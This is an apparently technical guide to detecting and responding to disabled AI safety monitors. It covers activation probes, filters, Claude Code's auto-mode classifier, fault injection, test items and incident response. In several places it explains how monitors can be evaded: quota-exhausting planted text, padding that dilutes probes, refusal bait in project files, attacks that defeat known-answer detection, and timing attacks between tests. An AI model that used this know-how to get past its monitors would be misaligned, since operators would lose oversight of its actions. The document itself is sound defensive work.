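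A judge that outputs its verdict first can't reason before deciding. An explanation written afterwards may help a person who reads the log, but it can't correct the verdict.

### Separate queues and quotas

If ten customers share a monitor, slow inputs from one of them delay the other nine. The operator could give each customer a separate queue with a tenth of the computing power. Every customer would then send one action every ten seconds, and a review would take 5 seconds instead of 0.5. By the formula, the average wait on an ordinary day would rise from 0.25 seconds to

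0.1 × 25 / (2 × 0.5) = 2.5 seconds.

Full separation therefore makes normal service ten times slower, because no customer can use capacity that the others leave idle. A faster alternative is to keep one server that reviews one action from each customer in turn. A customer with a backlog then mostly delays itself. The others may still wait for a review that is already running, so each review also needs a cap.

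Quotas should count computing time rather than requests, since one slow review can use as much time as 60 ordinary ones. In this example, a typical customer uses 3 seconds of the server's time per minute. A quota of 6 seconds per minute would leave room for busy periods, and two reviews that hit the 3-second cap would use it up.

An attacker could exploit the quota by planting text in a file that a customer's agents often read. The text could exhaust that customer's quota, so that the customer's other actions get no verdict either. In a fail-open system, this would disable the monitor for that customer, and nobody else would notice a slowdown. Separate quotas for each agent or document would further limit the damage.

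An operator can also give slow inputs their own queue. Suppose the main server stops each review at 3 seconds and passes unfinished ones to a second server, which allows 30 seconds for each. If 1% of actions are slow, they wait about 6.4 seconds for the second server and receive a verdict roughly 40 seconds after they arrived, so this suits actions that can wait that long. The second server falls behind once slow inputs exceed 3.3% of the total, but even then the average wait for the main server is about 0.65 seconds. The operator also has to pay for a second machine that gets little use on most days.

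### Classifiers that read a model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to score how harmful the text seems. It needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already done most of it. The probe generates no text, so an input can't prolong its analysis or make it refuse. The computation per token is nearly fixed, although the total still grows with the length of the text.

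Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic's design uses a probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues also report about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, which found one serious vulnerability. Those attempts aimed to extract dangerous information about weapons, so they tested whether people could fool the system but did not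 test whether an input could disable it.

An attacker could still target the larger classifier. If they could make every exchange look suspicious, the classifier would receive about 18 times its normal load. The operator could fall back on the probe's score, but would need to choose a threshold for using it alone, because the system normally averages the two scores.

Tests on long inputs exposed a serious weakness in older probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge. They trained most of the probes only on short texts, then hid harmful requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens made up mostly of harmless code.

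| How the monitor combines its evidence | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe: weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Probe: highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe: highest single-token scores (one variant) | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
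| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An average over a million tokens hardly changes when a hundred of them are harmful. The simplest probe's d′ fell from about 3.4 on short inputs to 0.2 on long ones, so padding alone disabled it without causing any delay or error. Looking for the most suspicious ten tokens solved most of the problem. One variant that looked for the most suspicious single tokens raised too many false alarms, because a long harmless text offers many chances for one. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long texts, which worked but was 22 times as expensive.

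Anthropic's results provide less evidence about length because Cunningham and colleagues cut off the texts in their analysis of the probe at 20,000 tokens. In the newer *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on agents' sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. When both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model judge detected 72.7%. Every method they tested got worse as sessions grew longer. The probe held up best, but only 29 sessions were long enough to test it beyond 128,000 tokens.

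Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed a working server with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe. A probe that does little arithmetic can therefore still add a noticeable delay, particularly if the server holds back each token until its score arrives, as theirs did.

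A probe can also fall behind the model it monitors. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that runs probes on live models. A probe that only observes has a queue for each request. When that queue is full, the library by default discards the oldest data and counts the loss. This keeps the model fast, but an attacker who could overload the probe might push a harmful passage out of the queue by following it with more text.

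Probes that can stop a request may have a time limit. After five timeouts or errors in a row, the library switches the probe back to its basic mode, in which the server waits until the probe finishes. An attacker who could cause five timeouts in a row might remove the limit. Khatri notes that even with the limit, waiting for one probe on vLLM, a popular program for running models, stalls every request in the batch.

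Operators can use probes only on models whose activations they can read, which excludes most models they rent through an API. A probe may also stop working when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that how much an update degraded a probe depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect, so operators should retest each probe after a model update.

### Filters for abnormal text

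Some disabling inputs look strange, and a filter can catch them before they reach an expensive monitor. Perplexity is a common measure of strangeness. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A random-looking string might have a perplexity of 5,000. The filter doesn't generate text, so its running time depends on the length of the input, and a small model can compute the perplexity.

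A perplexity filter works best on strings found by automated search, such as the 64-token input that made a Llama model write gibberish in experiments by Geiping and colleagues. But the filter can miss such a string in a long transcript. If 20 tokens in a 2,000-token transcript have a perplexity of 5,000 and the rest have a perplexity of 20, the overall perplexity is still only about 21.

Checking the text in blocks of 20 tokens would reveal the string but would also cause more false alarms. Passwords, compressed data and unusual code also look random. If the filter flagged one harmless block in 1,000, it would flag about 9.5% of harmless transcripts of that length, or 9,500 a day in the hypothetical service.

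Fluent text passes a perplexity filter because perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not what they do to a monitor. The bait in the Shai-Hulud malware worked because it read like a real request about weapons. The readable logic problems that Wang and colleagues used to prolong reasoning would also look fairly ordinary. Highly repetitive text can even have unusually low perplexity, since the model can soon predict the next phrase. A filter that flags only high perplexity would therefore miss the npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times. A check for repeated text would catch it with less computation.

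Kramár and colleagues provide related evidence, although they tested classifiers that look for harmful meaning rather than strangeness. Their chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreak methods, some of which add odd strings to a request, and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as natural-sounding stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 8.7% and 20.7% respectively. Since monitors that assess meaning often missed the rewritten attacks, a filter that assesses only word patterns is unlikely to stop them.

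An abnormal-text filter is useful as a first check that takes little compute, but operators shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the input is harmless or that the main monitor can judge it.

### Claude Code's auto mode as a worked design

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these limits. According to Anthropic, many actions never reach its classifier because Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then approves most read-only actions and file edits in the working directory. The classifier handles most of what remains, mainly shell commands and network operations.

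Letting some actions skip the classifier saves time but leaves gaps. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Users can close part of the gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which Anthropic describes as trading latency for coverage.

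The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model instructed to "err on the side of blocking" answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Allowed actions go ahead. If the model flags an action, it reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The server can reuse most of its work from the first reading.

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the whole process:

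| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed most of the false alarms but also reversed some correct blocks. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default classifier is now Sonnet 5.

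At the speeds assumed earlier, if 8.5% of actions need the second stage, the average review in the hypothetical service would take about 0.9 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for a judge that reasoned about every action.

The classifier also reads less than the agent does. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. If the agent follows a web page's instruction to send a password file to an outside address, the classifier receives only the tool call that would send it, which it can compare with the user's request. But it can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

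Anthropic designed these features to prevent wrong verdicts and reduce cost. Its engineering post doesn't discuss attacks that disable the classifier, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Feature | Purpose according to Anthropic | Likely effect on disabling attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One-token first stage | Decide most cases quickly and cheaply | There is no written analysis for an input to prolong |
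| Reasoning only after a flag | Remove false alarms | Stalling the analysis gains little if the flagged action stays blocked |
| No tool results | Keep hostile text from steering the classifier | Much slowdown text and refusal bait never reaches it |
| No explanations from the agent | Stop the agent from talking the classifier into approval | A hijacked agent has one less way to pass on disabling text |
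| Return to a person after repeated denials | Stop an agent that keeps pushing | Small, because some missing verdicts don't count as denials |

Judging by the second row, fewer dangerous actions would get through than usual if the second stage failed on every action and the program blocked whatever the first stage had flagged. But the program would also block about 8,500 harmless actions a day in the hypothetical service, instead of 400.

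Text that disables the classifier can still reach it. The agent may copy the text into a command or script, which the classifier has to read. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that often comes with the code, so an attacker could put refusal bait there. Anthropic's documentation describes removing tool results from requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but many sessions now use a review on the server instead.

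A safety filter can also block the classifier's request, as Anthropic's error reference shows. Claude Code then denies the action and tells the agent that the denial isn't a judgement about safety.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to approve actions. At the published false-alarm rate, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Denials caused by the safety filter don't count toward either limit. A separate rule can end the agent's turn after ten server responses in a row without a verdict.

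Returning control to a person also requires someone to be there. Anthropic's engineering post said that if no user was present, Claude Code would end the run once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working instead of stopping.

A person may also be a weaker check than the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts refused about 5%. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

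People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but 3% of ordinary permission prompts. A rare prompt that explains why the classifier has handed over control might therefore get a more careful review than one of dozens of routine requests, though the study didn't test this.

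## Noticing that a monitor has stopped working

A fallback acts only when the software recognises that a verdict is missing. Anthropic missed one such failure from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of this traffic reached a reviewer.

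Before launching a monitor, operators can look for such failures by causing them on purpose. Once it is live, they need regular tests, counts and rechecks.

### Acceptance tests before launch

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the rest of the system handles it. To test how a system handles a failed monitor, an engineer can use a small program that intercepts calls to the monitor and returns prepared replies, such as an error, half an analysis or a refusal. This doesn't require adversarial text, because the program calling the monitor receives the same reply whatever caused the failure.

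In the hypothetical service, the tester could have an agent upload a dummy file to an address the operator owns. After each fault, the tester checks that the service handled the upload as specified, that an alert reached somebody, and that the log records the true reason. The tester does best to look for the file at the destination, since a log entry that reads "blocked" could be wrong.

| Fault | Pass | Typical failure |
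|---|---|---|
| The monitor's server is off | The fallback decides, and the log records a service error | The log shows "approved" |
| The reply comes after the time limit | The fallback decides, and the log records a timeout | A late "allow" releases an upload that the program had blocked |
| The output is cut off or unreadable | The log records which of the two happened | The parser takes a stray word as the verdict |
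| The monitor refuses | The log records a refusal | The log shows an ordinary block |
| The input is too long | The log records a missing verdict | The monitor approves a shortened input |
| The program never calls the monitor | The upload doesn't run, because it has no recorded verdict | The upload runs and leaves no entry |
| The monitor answers "allow" to everything | An alarm goes off within the specified time | Nobody notices |

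A fail-open system can also pass these tests. If the operator has chosen to let a certain action go ahead without a verdict, the test checks that the action goes ahead and is logged as unchecked.

Rosenthal's distillation controller keeps the kind of log these tests require. When an unfinished safety simulation causes a block, the controller logs the block under a separate category, so nobody will mistake it for a detected danger. If the controller loses its connection to the language model, it raises a named error and marks that cycle as failed. Missing credentials or an unknown model name stop the program at start-up, before it makes any decisions.

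After fault injection, a tester might forget to remove the stand-in that gives prepared replies in place of the language model. The monitor in a live service could then always answer "allow". Rosenthal's software also guards against this mistake by preventing the stand-in from being created outside a test.

Operators should repeat the tests after every change to the model, its instructions or the software around it, because an update can change a default. The tests show how a system handles the failures on the tester's list, but not how easily an attacker could cause them or find others. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disabled or fooled Anthropic's agent monitors with modest effort while working inside the company.

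### Heartbeats and test items

A heartbeat is a small request that a program sends every few seconds to check that a service still responds. It detects a crashed server quickly and uses almost no computing power, but it doesn't show whether the monitor still classifies requests accurately. Cloudflare's older proxy, which gave every request a bot score of zero, would have passed a heartbeat test. Anthropic's classifiers would probably have passed one too, since the fault affected only one route to them.

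To check a monitor's judgement, an operator can send it test items, which are inputs with known right answers. Suppose that the hypothetical service sends its monitor one known-harmful item an hour, or 24 a day, and raises an alarm if the monitor catches 18 or fewer. If the monitor catches each item with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm on a given day is the sum of

C(24, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(24 − *k*)

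for every *k* from 0 to 18, where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 24.

| Share of harmful items the monitor catches | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 34% |
| 50% | 99.7% |

A healthy monitor would set off a false alarm about once in three years, and a monitor that had fallen to 50% would almost certainly set off a real one within a day. Smaller declines take longer to detect. A monitor that had fallen to 80% would have a 72% chance of setting off an alarm within three days.

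A second rule could detect a total failure before the end of the day by raising an alarm after three misses in a row. A healthy monitor would trigger this alarm about once a year. If the monitor began to allow everything, the alarm would go off within three hours.

The items have to resemble real work closely enough to test the whole system:

- They should enter by every route that real actions use. In Anthropic's case, only items sent through the human feedback platforms would have revealed the fault.
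- Some should be harmless, because a monitor that blocks everything would catch all 24 harmful items.
- They should do no damage if the monitor allows them, like the dummy upload above.
- Their wording should vary, and any label that marks them as tests should stay outside the text that the monitor reads. Otherwise, an attacker who learned to recognise the items could leave them alone and disable the monitor on everything else.
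- If the monitor gives no verdict on an item, the operator should count it as not caught and record the reason separately.

### How long a failure stays hidden

Safety engineers face the same problem with equipment that rarely has to act, such as a valve that should close in an emergency. If the valve jams, nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. For failures that only a test can reveal, the usual estimate is

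share of time unprotected ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

The estimate divides by two because a failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. It works when failures are rare compared with tests and each test reliably finds them.

Suppose a monitor fails once every 100 days. If the operator tests it every ten days, it is out of action for

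0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time.

If the operator tests it every hour, or 1/24 of a day, the share falls to

0.01 × (1/24) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.02%,

which is less than two hours a year.

If each repair takes four hours and the service keeps running without the monitor, it is unprotected for another 0.17% of the time, eight times as much as the delay in detection adds. More frequent tests would then make little difference, and faster repairs or a stricter fallback during repairs would help more.

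In a second incident, Anthropic took far longer to learn of the problem than to contain it. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API and used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

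The formula applies to accidents, whose timing is unrelated to that of harmful actions. An attacker can disable the monitor and act a few seconds later, so the share of the year without protection is a poor measure of the risk. If the tests run on the hour, an attacker who disables the monitor at five past has 55 minutes before the next test.

Testing the monitor at random times makes the gaps between tests unpredictable, but a short attack can still fall between tests. If tests run at random times, once an hour on average, the chance that one falls within a five-minute attack is about 8%.

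Many of the attacks described earlier last less than five minutes because they disable the monitor on a single input. The hypothetical service could miss six harmful actions a day this way while still catching its test items at the usual rate, so its operators would have to look at the real traffic to find them.

### Why the daily total hides an attack

An attacker who disables the monitor on six harmful actions a day raises the hypothetical service's daily missing verdicts from about 200 to 206. If the ordinary failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √200 ≈ 14, so a count of 206 or more would occur on about a third of days without an attack.

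An alarm set at 242 missing verdicts a day, three standard deviations above the average of 200, would usually stay silent even if the attacker disabled 30 checks a day. Adding up the counts over a longer period helps, but slowly. If the attacker disables six checks a day, after 30 days the attack has added 180 missing verdicts to an expected 6,000, an excess of 2.3 standard deviations. That might make an operator suspicious, but 180 harmful actions would already have escaped the monitor. Real failures also tend to come in bursts, for example during a server fault, which makes the total vary more, so an attack takes longer to detect.

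Counting missing verdicts separately for each level of risk makes the attack much easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 daily actions are high-risk, such as uploads to outside addresses. At the usual failure rate, two of them get no verdict. If all six of the attacker's actions are in this group, the count rises from two to eight, which would happen by chance on only about one day in 900.

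Counting missing verdicts by customer can be just as revealing. If 500 customers each account for 200 actions a day, each averages 0.4 missing verdicts a day. Across all 500 customers, chance would produce six from one customer in a day only about once in 500 days. The operator can't set the alarm threshold much lower than six, though. At three, the alarm would go off about four times a day without an attack, and people would soon ignore it.

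An attacker can respond by spreading the text across many customers' files, so it helps to also group missing verdicts by the document the agent had read, by passages that several inputs share, and by the kind of failure. Six refusals in one day may stand out in a service whose failures are nearly all timeouts.

The service should also compare its count of completed actions with its count of verdict records, because a check that never ran won't be logged as a missing verdict but will leave an action without a record. The count of actions has to come from a separate system, such as the program that carries out the uploads. At Anthropic, one setting switched off both the classifiers and their log, so the log alone couldn't have revealed the gap.

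### Rechecking every unjudged action

Counts can suggest that an attack is under way, but they don't identify the harmful actions. To find those, the operator can recheck every action that went ahead without a verdict. Those actions have already gone ahead, so the second check can use a slower model, a longer time limit or a human reviewer.

A second check is practical because missing verdicts are rare. Even if each of the 206 actions took a reasoning judge 2 minutes and 40 seconds, the worst-case time calculated earlier, a single server would finish in about nine hours. Like a backup monitor, the second check should be of a different kind from the original monitor where possible, and a person should review any actions it leaves unjudged.

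Rechecking comes too late to prevent the action, but it limits how long an attacker can keep repeating the action. It also shows the operator how often actions with missing verdicts are harmful, which is the probability *p* in the rule for choosing between blocking and allowing.

Anthropic's recheck of its human feedback platforms was much larger. The Next Web reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate tests to check that they really were tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless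 and harmful uses.

The company could do this only because it still had the raw transcripts. An operator who deletes transcripts after 30 days can't recheck a failure that takes eleven months to discover.

### Asking the monitor a control question

Separate test items reveal little about an attack that affects a single input, so an operator can instead include in that input a simple control task with a known answer. If the model fails the task when the suspect text is present, something in the text has probably interfered.

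Researchers developed this idea, called known-answer detection, to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads. A program sends a detector model a random string, called the key, with an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply lacks the key, the program treats the text as hostile. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this the most effective of the detectors it compared, but found none of them sufficient.

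In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to be unusually susceptible to planted instructions, so that they would reliably stop it from repeating the key. They alternated between searching for text that evaded the detector and adjusting the detector to catch it. The trained detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks in any combination of tasks they tested and raised almost no false alarms.

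One of these attacks made the application reply that it couldn't finish its task, much like a forced refusal, and the detector caught it every time. Each check took about 1.6 seconds on an older GPU, or 0.7 seconds with a smaller model that was almost as accurate.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the detector was tested on only 700 clean texts. It wrongly flagged one of them, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, or about 700 false alarms a day in the hypothetical service. The rate could be higher still for agents, whose transcripts are full of legitimate instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may mistake harmless instructions for an attack.

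They also tested attacks designed to evade the detector. On six of seven tasks, it missed at most 6% of the strongest kind. On the seventh, judging whether a text is positive or negative, it missed 87%. In that test, the attacker's task was the same as the application's, so the hostile text could push the model towards a wrong answer without containing an instruction. An attacker who wants a monitor to judge a harmful action as harmless is in the same position. The control question is therefore a poor defence against attacks that fool a monitor, even where it detects attacks that disable one.

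Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a more basic flaw. The detector model reads the key and the hostile text in the same prompt, so the text can take control of the model and still make it return the right key. Their handwritten attack required no access to the model's internals. The DataSentinel detector caught 1.3% to 12.7% of the attack inputs on six tasks and 53.5% on the seventh, which was the kind of task used to train it.

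Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks based on a similar idea, and their detector caught all of them. The difference suggests that the detector had learned to resist particular wordings rather than the idea behind them. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues more broadly that evaluations often overestimate how well recent defences work.

Choudhary and colleagues also report that the specially trained detector missed 47% to 99% of their attacks, while the original model missed 5% to 12%. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the original model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks. The trained detector's high miss rate is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on it.

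Another difficulty is that the control question usually goes to a separate detector model, which may still work on text that disables the monitor. For example, a small open model might repeat the key even when its input includes a passage about weapons that makes a safety-trained judge refuse.

Using the same model for both jobs doesn't solve this if it does them in separate calls. Liu and colleagues tested this setup with two models that other researchers had trained to resist planted instructions. Optimised attack texts almost always left the key intact, but the models got worse at recognising hate speech, a task much like a monitor's. On texts that had passed the check, their scores fell from 0.65 to 0.45 and from 0.70 to 0.50. A correct answer to the control question therefore didn't show that the model could still judge the text.

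The check is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the key is missing, the program can record a missing verdict and use the fallback. If the key is present, the program should continue with its other checks as if it had not run this one. Like other fail-closed checks, a detector that blocks a whole input can cause a denial of service, as *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) notes.

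A control question could also test the monitor's judgement. For a high-risk action, the program could send the monitor a second copy of the agent's history, with an obviously harmful action in place of the real one. If the monitor allows that too, the history may have disabled it, and its verdict on the real action can't be trusted. For 1,000 high-risk actions a day, this would add only 1% to the number of reviews. The substitute actions would have to be blatant, because a working monitor that missed 5% of them would cause 50 false alarms a day. The check would also miss an attack that instructs the monitor to allow only one particular upload, because the monitor would still block the substitute action. Neither DataSentinel nor its critics tested such a check.

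### What companies publish about coverage

A few AI companies now publish how much of their internal traffic their monitors cover. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* reports that the company monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sends more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. Most of the remaining 0.1% comes from custom or local set-ups. With the same gap, the hypothetical service would run 100 actions a day unchecked, half the number of verdicts that ordinarily go missing.

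Anthropic's coverage varies much more by kind of internal traffic. The figures come from a table in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's interpretation of the company's report. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent programs, but only the model's output. Another, which also reads the input, covers 25% of tool calls with a significant effect from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

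These differences in coverage matter for rare events. If six harmful actions fell in the group with 25% coverage, the monitor would have an 82% chance of reading at least one, compared with 1.2% in the group with 0.2% coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

Besides checking coverage, an operator should follow test items all the way to the person who would act on them, because a later filter could remove an item that the monitor flagged correctly. Anthropic filters its monitor's alerts for false positives, and about 50 records a week reach a researcher, according to rud.is.

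These coverage figures count the traffic a monitor was meant to read. They don't show how often it timed out, refused or returned something unreadable. A company could report 99.9% coverage while its monitor failed on 1% of what it covered. A useful report would give the rate of missing verdicts for each kind of traffic, the longest outage, and how long each failure went unnoticed.

### Responding to a disabled monitor

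Suppose a test item fails at 14:00 in the hypothetical service, and an engineer finds that the monitor now allows everything. The last successful test was at 13:00, so up to an hour of verdicts may be useless.

The operator should first switch the affected actions to their fallback and quarantine the suspect input, which means keeping an exact copy for investigation while preventing agents and monitors from reading the original. If the text is in a shared file, other agents may already have it in their histories, so their actions need the fallback too. Engineers should be careful about asking an AI assistant to analyse the copy, because the text may also disable the assistant.

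The operator next needs to recheck past approvals as well as missing verdicts, because a monitor that allows everything leaves a log full of normal approvals. About 4,200 actions ran during the hour. At 6.4 seconds each, a second reasoning judge would need about seven and a half hours on one server, or less than an hour on ten. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, people will have to read about 80 transcripts. The operator can start with actions that can still be stopped or undone, such as a scheduled payment, and then look at those that may require a warning to a customer.

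The operator should test the second judge on known items that contain the suspect text before trusting it. The hour before the failed test is only a starting point for the recheck. If the text had been disabling the monitor on individual inputs, the earlier test items would still have passed, so the recheck has to go back to the day the text first appeared.

Before the monitor returns to normal service, it should pass the acceptance test for this kind of failure and a fresh set of test items, some with the suspect text added. A heartbeat alone isn't enough evidence to restore service. Once the monitor passes, the operator can return traffic to it gradually, so that the backlog of held actions doesn't overload it, and remove any temporary override. The operator should also add the input that caused the failure to the permanent test set.

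The operator should also look for the same weakness elsewhere and correct any claims that relied on the monitor. Anthropic concluded that its eleven-month gap made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about. It also revised its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the human feedback platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".
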